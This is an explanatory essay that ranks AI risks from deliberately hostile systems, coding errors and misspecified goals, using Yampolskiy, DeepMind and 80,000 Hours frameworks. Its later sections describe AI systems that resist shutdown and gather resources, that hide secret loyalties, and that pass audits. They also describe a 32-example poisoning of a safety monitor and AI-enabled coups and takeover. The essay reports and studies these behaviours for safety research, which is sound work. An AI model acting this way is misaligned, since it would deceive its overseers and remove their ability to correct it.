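# How to rank AI risks: systems built to harm, coding errors and misspecified goals

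## Three sources of danger and the criteria for ranking them

Researchers often sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by three causes. People can build an AI system to do harm, or tamper with a harmless one until it does. A programmer can make an error that causes a system to do something its author didn't intend. The makers can also give a system a goal that differs from what they want, so that it does harm by pursuing that goal well. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) ranked deliberate malice above the other two. Other researchers order them differently. The order matters because money and skilled people are scarce, and because each danger needs a different remedy. Better passwords, for example, don't fix a system whose owners have given it a bad goal.

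### One system, three failures

A hospital might use software to set insulin doses. Every few minutes, the software reads each patient's blood sugar from a sensor and calculates how much insulin a pump should deliver. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage slowly, while too much can lower it so far that the patient loses consciousness or dies.

A system is *hostile by design* if people have built or altered it so that it harms others. Suppose a program scores each possible dose of a medicine and picks one that will bring blood sugar close to a safe level. If a contractor with access to the code reverses one sign in the scoring formula, the program will pick doses that push blood sugar away from that level. Yampolskiy gives a similar case, in which a flipped sign turns a system meant to cure cancer into one that maximises the number of cases. The people who could do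 this include programmers, testers, outside hackers and anyone able to slip unsafe examples into the training data. *Misuse*, a separate idea, means using a general-purpose AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes, as when someone asks a chatbot to help plan a poisoning.

Now suppose nobody tampers with anything, but the hospital changes its supplier of sensors. The old sensors reported blood sugar in millimoles per litre, and the new ones use milligrams per decilitre, which gives a number about 18 times larger for the same blood. The programmer forgets to convert the units, so the software treats a healthy reading of 100 as an extreme emergency and orders an enormous dose. This is a *coding error*, a fault that makes a program do something other than what its author meant. In a *semantic error*, code runs but expresses the wrong thing, or a system misreads an instruction, as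 when a nurse says "fifteen units" and the speech recogniser records fifty. Semantic errors belong with coding errors here because in both cases the maker's intention is sound but the machine fails to carry it out.

In a third version the code is faultless and the staff are honest, but the managers score the software on how many high readings it brings back to normal. The software can only correct a high reading if there is one, so the policy with the best score is to give too little insulin at breakfast, let blood sugar climb, and bring it down by mid-morning, every day. This is *goal misspecification*. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the standard example, taken from a textbook, of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the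 same dirt and clean it up again. A better target would be a clean floor for the robot and, for the hospital, the hours each patient spends in the safe range.

These types describe where a danger comes from, which the harm itself may not reveal. A saboteur or a tired programmer could reverse a sign, and Yampolskiy even allows for a cosmic ray that flips a single bit in the hardware, which would be no one's fault. The patients would fare the same in each case, so an investigator would have to check the records of who changed the code and when. One type can also lead to another, as when a coding error makes sabotage possible. Russell and colleagues point out that security at the lowest level depends heavily on freedom from bugs, and cite Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, as the kind of vulnerability that attackers exploit.

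### Building the system right and building the right system

Russell and colleagues divide research on robust AI under four headings. Verification concerns the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity concerns "Did I build the right system?" Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties, and control means keeping the ability to correct a system after it has started to operate. Coding errors are failures of verification, misspecified goals are failures of validity, and sabotage is a failure of security. Control is useful against all three. The scheme leaves out builders who want the system to do harm. They are authorised parties, so security in this sense will not stop them.

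The form of a proof about a system makes the difference between verification and validity clearer. Such a proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the insulin software, φ might be that the sensors are accurate and that patients eat within half an hour of a mealtime dose, while ψ is whatever the hospital has written down as good performance. Even with a correct proof, the assumptions may be false, as when lunch comes late and a patient has had a full dose of insulin but no food. The requirements may also be the wrong ones, as with the count of corrected readings.

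A late lunch does not fit neatly under any of the three types, because the code and the target are both sound and the fault is a mistaken belief about the world. A wrong ψ is goal misspecification, which Russell and colleagues say proof cannot remove because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against. They add that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, as people who verify software often find. Methods that work well against coding errors can leave misspecified goals untouched, which is one reason to keep the two apart when ranking them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also separates the work of specifying the properties a system should have, validating that those properties are desirable, building the system, and verifying that it meets the specification.

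### Technical and philosophical failure

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different distinction in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter about attempts to build an AI that would be good for humanity. In a *technical failure*, the system does not work as its maker thinks it does. In a *philosophical failure*, the maker aims at the wrong thing, so even complete success would help nobody. Yudkowsky calls the categories informal and fuzzy, and one project can suffer from both.

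The chapter's example of philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to bring about a favourite political system, sincerely believing that this will make people happy. If that belief is false, an AI whose goal was happiness could in principle discover the mistake and change course. But the programmer has made the political system the AI's goal, when it was meant as a means to happiness, and the AI has no way to reconsider it.

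Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure by retelling a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network trained to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers had 100 photographs of forest with tanks and 100 without. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then sorted the remaining 100 pictures perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones.

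Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then making that happiness the basic motive of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky argued that if the recogniser could not tell a smiling person from a tiny drawing of a smile, a superintelligent system built on it might fill the galaxy with such drawings.

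In *Reply to AIRisk*, a response to an earlier draft of the chapter, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused a general framework, in which a machine learns from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network, and that even such a network can learn to tell drawings from faces. Hibbard also thought the example contradicted itself, since it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a face from a doodle. The first objection is fair on its narrow point, because more varied training pictures would fix that particular confusion. The second is weaker, because a machine could know the difference and still have a motive that treats both alike. The chapter's answer to this line of thought is that the code determines what the machine does, including what it does with its knowledge of its makers' wishes, and is not a set of instructions that the machine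 reviews and sends back if they seem mistaken.

Technical failure is therefore a broader category than coding error. The tank network's code had no bug, but the network learned the wrong lesson from its training pictures. If a system pursues such a lesson as its goal, the result is goal misspecification, even though Yudkowsky would classify it as technical failure. Philosophical failure covers only the cases of goal misspecification in which the makers chose the wrong goal at the outset. Yudkowsky's scheme leaves out sabotage because it classifies the failures of people who were trying to do good.

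### How the types match Google DeepMind's terms

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses a third set of terms. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks, and divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse occurs when a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake occurs when the system's outputs lead directly to harm that it did not foresee. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many parties, with no single one at fault.

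| Source of danger | Nearest DeepMind term | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile by design | Misuse | A developer who sets out to build a harmful system is not acting against the developer's intent. A saboteur changes the system instead of instructing it. |
| Coding error | Mistake | Sound code can make a mistake if it lacks information. Faulty code can produce a system that does harm knowingly. |
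| Misspecified goal | Misalignment | A simple program with a bad target does not know that it is acting against anyone's wishes. |

Shah and colleagues give an example of the second row. An AI system running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a blackout. This can happen even if its code has no errors.

The definition in the third row depends on the word "knowingly". Shah and colleagues use it broadly enough to include a bias that a model has absorbed like an instinct, and a model that training has led to believe sincerely that its developers are wrong. Even so, only some cases of goal misspecification count as misalignment under this definition. An AI agent that is given the insulin software's bad target and pursues it despite understanding what the doctors want is misaligned, but a plain optimising program with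 the same target is not. Misalignment is also commonly used more loosely to mean a system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, whatever the cause.

DeepMind's researchers grouped dangers by the defences they call for. They describe their areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Anyone who applies a ranking of misuse, misalignment and mistakes to the three causes, or the reverse, has to check that the disputed cases have not moved to a different category.

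### The four criteria

There are at least four criteria for deciding which danger deserves attention first. *Likelihood* is the probability that the harm will occur within a stated period. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be. *Tractability* is the share of the problem that a given increase in effort would remove. *Neglectedness* is how little effort the problem receives now.

Likelihood and severity combine into *expected harm*:

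expected harm = probability × harm

A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives and a certainty of losing 10 both have an expected harm of 10 lives, so a person who thinks one large disaster is worse than many small accidents with the same total has to build that view into the harm figure. The figure depends on other values too, and two researchers could agree on every fact about an AI disaster and still put very different numbers on its severity. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that now puts risks from advanced AI at the top of its list, compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but enormously worse if the generations that would never exist count as well.

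Expected harm measures the size of a problem. It does not tell a funder what the next researcher or the next million dollars would achieve, and for that the other two criteria are necessary. The informal advice in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* is to look for a problem that is big, neglected and solvable. A more exact version, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, turns the same three ideas into quantities that multiply together. Scale is the good that solving the problem would do, which for a risk can be its expected harm. Solvability, the charity's word for tractability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on the resources already at work: if a problem receives R units, one more unit is an increase of 1/R. Multiplying the three gives:

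value of extra work = expected harm × share removed by doubling resources ÷ present resources

Before 2017, the charity 80,000 Hours scored solvability by a qualitative judgement of how easy progress looked. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80,000 Hours, 2017) replaced that judgement with the percentage of a problem that doubling the effort on it would solve, mainly because this made the mathematics clean and required fewer assumptions. The figure might be between 10% and 100% for an easy problem and 1% for a hard one.

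The change also helps with double counting, which 80,000 Hours describes as a fault in the informal version. A problem with ten people working on it often looks easy to improve because so few have tried, so a loose score for "how much could one more person do?" would reward it twice, once for being tractable and once for being neglected. Asking about a doubling removes this overlap. Whether a field grows from ten people to twenty or from 3,000 to 6,000, its size enters the calculation only once, in the division by R.

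Dividing by R assumes that each unit in the doubling contributes equally. 80,000 Hours thinks it more likely that returns diminish logarithmically, with each doubling removing about the same amount however large the field has grown. The first extra unit would then be worth about 1.44 times (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2) what the formula gives. This factor is the same for every problem, so it does not change the ranking.

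How broadly each problem is defined can distort the ranking. A narrow, well-chosen problem tends to score higher than a broad one, as malaria does compared with "global health". 80,000 Hours concedes that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. "Sabotage of hospital software" would get a different score from "AI systems that people make hostile", and it would be unfair to compare such a narrow category with "all coding errors".

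### A worked example

The figures below are invented and are not estimates of any real risk. Harm and resources are in arbitrary units, and all the probabilities cover the same period.

| | Probability | Harm | Expected harm | Share removed by doubling | Present resources | Value of one extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile by design | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 50 | 0.02 |
| Errors | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 20% | 300 | 0.006 |
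| Misspecified goals | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 0.1 |

Hostile design has an expected harm of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Doubling the present 50 units of work would remove 5% of that, or 1 unit of harm, which is 0.02 for each added unit of work. The other rows work the same way.

Coding errors are by far the most likely to happen. Hostile systems have the largest expected harm, twice that of misspecified goals. But one more unit of work does the most good on misspecified goals, five times as much as on hostile systems and nearly 17 times as much as on coding errors. The type that ranks first in this table therefore depends on whether researchers rank by likelihood, expected harm or the benefit of additional work.

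In real priority lists, a project's rank can change with the criterion used. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes a project to develop a risk management framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The project ranks tenth for importance but fourth for cost-effectiveness.

In the example, much of the lead of misspecified goals comes from the last division. If all three types received equal resources, errors would come first, because doubling those resources would remove 1.8 units of harm from errors and 1 unit from each of the other two. Some critics distrust a criterion that affects the ranking this much, and the essay *against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives it too much weight.

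The ranking also depends on how an analyst counts resources. If errors receive only 10 units, with everything else unchanged, one extra unit is worth 9 × 20% ÷ 10, or 0.18, and errors move from last place to first. Errors overtake misspecified goals once they receive fewer than 18 units.

That could be because people really do neglect errors, or because of an accounting mistake. Ordinary software testing prevents many errors in AI systems, but because people don't think of it as AI safety, an analyst might leave it out and count only the 10 units of work aimed specifically at AI. 80,000 Hours allows this, and usually counts only direct effort itself, provided the analyst adjusts solvability to match. If the other 290 units of testing continue anyway, doubling the 10 raises the total from 300 to 310. With logarithmic returns, that removes a little under 1% of the problem instead of 20%. The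 value of an extra unit is then about 0.0085, and errors rank last again.

Even careful figures of this kind are rough. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when one problem scores about 100 times higher than another, and it regards gaps of up to about thirtyfold as close calls. Every gap in the table's last column is less than thirtyfold.

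## The case for ranking deliberately hostile AI first

Yampolskiy based the 2015 ranking on a classification of the ways an AI system can become dangerous. The four causes are deliberate human action, human mistakes, the system's environment, and the system independently modifying itself. Each can act before or after deployment, when people start to use the system, so there are eight pathways. The examples in the table all come from Yampolskiy's paper.

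| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a robot soldier, or an insider sabotages a project | A hacker takes over a working system, or its user orders it to commit a crime |
| By mistake | Programmers leave in a bug, or choose a goal that conflicts with human values | The system mishears a command, or a user gives a badly thought-out one |
| Environment | Someone runs an AI program found in a radio signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
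| Independently | A system that keeps improving itself develops goals of its own | A system behaves well for years, passes every test and then tries to seize power |

Yampolskiy ranked malice above the category "by mistake", which includes both coding errors and misspecified goals, but he did not rank those two against each other. He thought the familiar film story in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels was probably the least likely path.

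Some systems could fit in more than one row. Yampolskiy gives the examples of an AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce Sharia law and a Western AI built to enforce liberal democracy. Each side might consider the other's AI malevolent. The paper classifies both as design mistakes, although each works as its builders intended. If such a system harms the people it governs, it fits the first row better.

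### Yampolskiy's reasons

In 2015, most AI safety research dealt with systems that are dangerous because of poor design. Yampolskiy accepted that coding errors and badly chosen goals were dangerous, but called intentional malevolent design the most important problem in the field.

The main argument is that a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault. Someone sabotaging a hospital's insulin software could leave out a unit conversion, give the program a bad target and switch off the alarm that warns the nurses. An honest team would be very unlikely to make all three mistakes in one system. Yampolskiy concluded that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against.

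Critics of AI safety research had said that the predicted dangers were side effects of particular designs and might never appear in the systems people built. Yampolskiy replied that this objection doesn't apply to a system whose builder wants it to do harm. The reply is sound, since researchers would still have a danger to study even if every fear about accidents proved wrong. But it doesn't show that hostile systems are likely, and a malicious builder would still have to get a complicated machine to work. It also doesn't answer people who doubt that any AI will ever be powerful enough to do great harm.

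Yampolskiy thought that little could be done to defend against deliberate threats once AI was widespread. A benevolent superintelligence might prevent people from building malevolent ones later, but this would fail if a malevolent one came first, or if the benevolent one had practical limits. Yampolskiy also saw little chance of preventing people from creating malevolent AI until governments made it a crime, which would first require them to distinguish it from ordinary improvements in weapons.

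That last difficulty matters because weapons were Yampolskiy's main evidence that people would build such systems. He states, without citing a source, that armed forces funded a majority of AI researchers, and he names robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons as the main kinds of purposefully dangerous AI. Military robots at the time left the decision to kill to a person, but Yampolskiy thought their owners could change that whenever they liked.

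### Who might build a hostile system

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, added an argument from neglect. They wrote that hundreds of papers had proposed ways to make a safe machine, but as far as they knew nobody had published anything on how to design a malevolent one. Computer security researchers publish the attacks they discover so that others can build defences, and Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted people trying to prevent a hostile AI to have the same sort of information. They left out design details that would help an attacker, unless those details were obvious or quick to fix. They also asked researchers who found new problems to publish a solution before releasing any dangerous code.

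Their list of possible perpetrators begins with armed forces that want dominance, governments that want to control people or bring down other governments, and corporations that want a monopoly. Next come would-be rulers of the world (called "villains" in the paper), hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people who want an AI to kill them, psychopaths who want a place in history, and criminals who want a machine to take the risk and the blame. The last two entries are people who take no precautions because they deny that AI is risky, and unethical safety researchers who build a dangerous system to justify their funding. Yampolskiy's 2016 article for general readers, *Fighting malevolent AI* in The Conversation, left out the villains and the depressed people.

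These groups want to do very different amounts of harm. A doomsday cult may want everyone dead, but a criminal needs victims with money and a corporation needs customers. The risk deniers intend no harm, so a disaster they caused would count as a mistake in Yampolskiy's own classification. Pistono and Yampolskiy stressed how numerous the attempts could be, but they did not estimate how many of these groups would have the skill and money to succeed.

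The claim that hostile AI is neglected also depends on which work is counted. In The Conversation, Yampolskiy put the number of AI researchers at roughly 10,000, with about 100 working full time on how general-purpose AI might fail and very few of those on malevolent AI. But computer security was already a large field, and his 2015 paper had described an international campaign against autonomous weapons. If that work counts as effort against hostile AI, the problem is much less neglected.

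### What the main argument proves

Suppose a malicious designer really can reproduce any fault that arises by accident. Then for every accidental disaster there is a possible hostile system that would do at least as much harm. If S stands for severity, this means:

worst possible S (hostile) ≥ worst possible S (any other type)

The argument gets no further than this. Hostile systems could still be less harmful on average than faulty ones, and perhaps nobody will build the worst of them. To rank hostile design first by expected harm, one would have to show that:

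P (hostile) × average S (hostile) > P (other) × average S (other)

Here P is likelihood, and the average covers the disasters that might occur. For hostile AI to rank first, the inequality has to hold against both coding errors and misspecified goals.

Two risks can have equally bad worst cases but different expected harm, as some invented figures show. The worst possible outcome scores 1,000 for both hostile design and misspecified goals. Hostile design has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, with an average severity of 300, so its expected harm is 3. Misspecified goals have a 4% chance, with an average severity of 200, so their expected harm is 8. Misspecified goals therefore rank higher on expected harm, even though the average hostile disaster is worse.

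Even the first inequality depends on the designer's skill. A saboteur can leave out a unit conversion, but Yampolskiy lists several failures under "independently" that nobody would foresee or know how to produce. A malicious designer could only copy the conditions in which those failures tend to arise and wait for them to happen.

In The Conversation, Yampolskiy put the argument differently, writing that a purposefully dangerous AI is "just as likely" as any other to have the remaining safety problems and will probably have the direst consequences. This is a better argument because it takes likelihood into account. It compares one hostile system with one ordinary system. Both can go wrong by accident, but the hostile one also does the harm its builder wanted.

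But there are many more ordinary systems than hostile ones. Call the expected accidental harm from a single system *a*, and the extra harm from malice *m*. If there are N ordinary systems for each hostile one, hostile systems do more harm in total only if:

a + m > N × a

If there are 1,000 ordinary systems for each hostile one, hostile AI ranks first only if a hostile system's expected harm is more than 1,000 times that of an ordinary one. That could well be true, since most ordinary systems do hardly any harm, but it needs evidence. The closest thing to a figure in Yampolskiy's 2015 paper comes from the futurist Thomas Frey, who wrote that one "slightly deranged psycho-bot" could easily be a thousand times more destructive than a suicide bomber. Frey was comparing robots with human attackers, so his claim doesn't show how hostile robots compare with faulty ones.

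The difficulty of defending against hostile AI can even count against ranking it first. If almost nothing can be done about hostile AI once AI is widespread, extra work at that stage would achieve little, and a researcher might do more good by preventing errors. Yampolskiy's pessimism is a better reason to act early than to put in more effort later.

### Malevolent people in power

Later researchers made a stronger case by looking at the people in charge of AI. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focused on leaders with very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. They argued that such people often reach power, partly because people with these traits tend to be obsessed with power and the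 traits may even help them get it.

In their view, the most extreme risks come from a malevolent person controlling advanced technology. A dictator with obedient AI might rule permanently, or carry out threats that a milder leader would never make. Malevolent people also take more risks, so one running an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions, which makes a misaligned system more likely.

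This gives Yampolskiy's main argument a mechanism it lacked. A reckless leader doesn't need to know how to build a misaligned system, or even to want one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar route, in which some operators deliberately deploy AI systems that act to preserve themselves, because the operators misjudge the danger or accept it for profit or to do damage. An analyst who counts such disasters under malice has to leave them out of the total for misspecified goals to avoid counting them twice.

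Althaus and Baumann said they were only somewhat confident in the link between malevolent leaders and wider dangers such as war and extremism, and called the evidence for it fairly weak. Political instability or ideology might explain the worst atrocities better than personality does, and historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm. Studies of diagnosed psychopaths don't resolve the question, because they miss the most dangerous people, who have enough self-control to avoid both prison and the clinic. The charity 80,000 Hours rates the problem only "Sometimes recommended" in *Risks from malevolent actors*, because it knows of fewer good openings for work on it than on its top problems.

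### Coups with the help of AI

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson and colleagues, gives a more specific account of how a few people could use AI to take over a country. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. The paper argues that AI systems that outperform the best human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking could remove this check in three ways.

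The first is open loyalty to one person. A head of state might insist that military robots put the leader's orders above the law. The second is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve the public while serving someone else. The third is exclusive access, in which an executive or official has sole use of systems far better than anyone else's and uses them for weapons, propaganda and political planning.

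Secret loyalty could spread from one AI system to the next. The head of an AI company could replace the research staff with AI systems that answer only to him or her. Those systems could then build new ones that are secretly loyal to the same person, which would build the same loyalty into their successors. Eventually the army could buy robots and communication networks that contain it. The plotter might not need the whole army, since Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

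A secret loyalty is a clear case of hostile design, because someone has altered the system to work against people who rely on it. Exclusive access is different, because the AI may have nothing wrong with it and simply do what its owner asks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will happen, and that anyone predicting one must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues do explain this, arguing that strikes and disobedience stop working once AI can replace the people who refuse. Their argument is strongest for armies and offices that have already handed most of their work to machines.

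In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson ranks coups as comparable in importance to AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, and as much more neglected. Davidson argues that the case for working on coups is still strong even if a takeover by people is only a tenth as bad. If the two are also equally likely and tractable, an additional researcher does more good working on coups as long as coups receive less than a tenth of the resources that AI takeover does.

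Unlike Yampolskiy in 2015, Davidson also estimates a probability. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years at about 10%. This is a judgement about events with no close precedent. It also covers all three routes, so the probability for hostile design alone must be smaller.

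These arguments have influenced at least one published ranking. 80,000 Hours' profile of AI risk had dealt mainly with systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, the charity added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. It said they might be even more important for people to consider than AI takeover, because so few people work on power grabs. It also said the problem could look less pressing after more study, or could mostly disappear if people dealt with the other problems on the list.

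### Evidence on secret loyalties

Researchers have begun to test whether secret loyalties are possible. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two ways they can vary. A loyalty may be active all the time or only when a certain password or signal appears. The model may do one fixed thing, such as inserting a particular security flaw into code, or decide for itself how best to help its *principal*, the person or organisation it secretly serves.

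In a 2026 experiment described in the agenda, Alfie Lamerton and a colleague trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a family of openly available language models, to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic levels of access couldn't tell the altered models from normal ones by their behaviour alone. Questioning the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly how the loyalty operated. In another experiment, 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a hidden weakness into a safety monitor, and the monitor's performance dropped so little that testers could miss the drop.

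These loyalties were narrow, however. The coup scenario depends on a model that looks for its own opportunities and chooses its own methods, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says it is still an open question whether anyone can train one. The agenda's example from a real product is also ambiguous. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this and that the behaviour arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

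*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the position paper behind the agenda, asks technical researchers to prioritize the problem, partly because a loyalty to a specific person gives defenders something definite to look for. *AI Integrity* (2026) places the threat within a wider group of attacks. It distinguishes *sabotage*, which makes a model worse at its job, from *subversion*, which makes it work for the attacker. Its recommendations include strict control over access to the training systems, tamper-proof records, and inspection of the finished model.

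### Whether malice is the hardest danger to defend against

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 post, directly contradicts Yampolskiy's claim about defence. Its author expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years, but considers them easier to defend against than misalignment, for five reasons:

- Defenders may be able to copy the attacker's training method, study the traces it leaves and search for them in other models. The author calls this only a possibility.
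- An attacker will probably use an automated AI researcher to do the work, and will have to give it instructions in ordinary language. Monitors can read those instructions even if they can't follow everything the AI does.
- Models from different companies are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so they can check each other's work. Misalignment could affect every company's models at once.
- A company that catches an attacker can dismiss or prosecute that person. Catching one misaligned model doesn't stop the next round of training from producing another.
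- There are few plausible principals, perhaps 25 of high priority and between 500 and 2,000 more if every insider counts. Auditors can test a model for loyalty to each.

The attacker also has to make the loyalty last. If they insert it nine months into a year of training, the remaining three months may remove it unless the attacker also trains the model to resist correction and hide its aims from evaluators.

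These five reasons are good when the defenders are honest and have access to the model. They are weaker in the case that most worries Davidson and colleagues, where the attacker runs the company and may control the people who read the logs. Checks between companies would also lose much of their value if one company pulled far ahead, which is more likely than not according to the 2026 post. Foreign intelligence services are harder to expel or prosecute than employees. None of the five helps much against an army or a cult that builds its own hostile system, because no honest developer is there to inspect it. Yampolskiy's claim is most convincing for systems like that.

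### Yampolskiy's later view

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) repeats the ranking and adds that a safety mechanism does not work unless it can resist malevolent people. But the paper also makes a much more general argument, drawn from computer security, that every security system eventually fails and that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be final. On this view, an attack is one way for the safeguards to fail, alongside bugs, faulty hardware and a system that discards the values its makers gave it.

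In *Roman Yampolskiy*, a later, undated Digital Disruption interview, the host asked whether accidental or deliberate harm was the greater concern. Yampolskiy said that as long as AI is a tool, malicious intent is "strictly worse", because accidents usually have limited scope. He expected little difference between a superintelligent agent that destroys the planet by accident and one that does it on purpose. This doesn't quite withdraw the 2015 ranking, because the purpose in question is the machine's, which may differ from its builder's. But it does mean that human malice is clearly the greater concern only while people can still direct the system.

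Yampolskiy's estimate of the probability of extinction also limits how much malice can add to it. The Digital Disruption host put the probability at 99.99% within a hundred years, and Yampolskiy answered, "Keep adding nines." If that is right, malice can raise it by at most one in ten thousand. Malice could still make the outcome worse than extinction, and Yampolskiy named a malicious payload as one reason a superintelligence might torture people.

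By the time of a September 2026 interview with The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy's main claim was that nobody could control a general superintelligence. Yampolskiy mentioned malevolent users and hackers only as examples of what a perfectly safe system would have to withstand for ever. In 2016 Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had seen no conceivable way to stop people from building general AI, since a small team might do it in a garage. Ten years later Yampolskiy wanted a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with the United States and China putting pressure on the leading laboratories. Such a ban would have to hold against people determined to break it, including the armies, cults and criminals on the 2016 list.

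## The case for ranking misspecified goals first

Other researchers worried, long before Yampolskiy did, more about losing control of AI than about malice. They include Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. In their view, the most dangerous AI would be a very capable system with the wrong goal, and its builders might have meant no harm.

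In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute summed up the view: "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence." People who build a hydroelectric dam may flood an ants' nest without hating ants, because they are much better than ants at getting what they want and the ants' survival isn't part of it. "Malevolence" here means the machine's own, as in films about evil robots. The quotation doesn't compare accidents with people making an AI harmful on purpose, so ranking those two risks needs a further argument.

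The current version of the case is set out in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and Soares is its president. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book but consider it closer than any other text to a canonical statement of the case. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement from the same year, puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments act soon and aggressively.

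### The argument in steps

Saying exactly what people want is hard. Human values have many parts, and MIRI argues that a superintelligence with only some of them as its goals would be liable to sacrifice the others. Russell makes the point mathematically, with a system that chooses values for n variables but has an objective that depends on only k of them. If setting one of the other variables to an extreme improves the objective even slightly, the system will do so, and the result can be terrible if people care about that variable. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that obedience wouldn't remove the difficulty, because people would struggle to give sensible instructions to something so much more intelligent than themselves.

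A capable system also pursues the goal it has, which may not be the one its makers intended. MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, the leading chess program, which plays to win whatever its opponent does but changes its plans as soon as a move blocks them. MIRI argues that long, complicated tasks in the real world require the same combination of fixed goals and flexible plans, so companies that want AI to do such tasks will build systems that have it.

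The system might understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal it has, a possibility also at issue in Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) compares this to aliens who tell people that they created humanity to eat its own children and offer to insert the missing gene for doing so. People would understand the explanation and fight the aliens anyway.

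The next step is *instrumental convergence*, an idea that Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed. Some things are useful for almost any goal, as fuel is useful to drivers wherever they are going. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, applies this to AI. A system is less likely to achieve its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, and more likely to achieve it with more computers, money and energy. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, even without a survival instinct.

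If these steps are right, the danger doesn't depend on ill will and grows with the system's abilities. It may also be impossible to correct. Alexander pointed out that when Google Maps routes someone off a cliff, Google fixes the program. A system more powerful than its makers could prevent the fix. Engineers normally make technology safe by learning from its failures, but MIRI doubts that they would get a second attempt with such a system.

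Instrumental convergence is the step philosophers have disputed most closely. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss an objection by Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that extreme power may serve a goal no better than a moderate amount. Trying to overpower humanity also has drawbacks, and a more specialised method might work better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to people, and that it could seek power alongside more direct methods. They also distinguish closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure, which have no limit in time or space. Extra power keeps helping with an open-ended goal, and they expect commercial incentives to favour systems with such goals.

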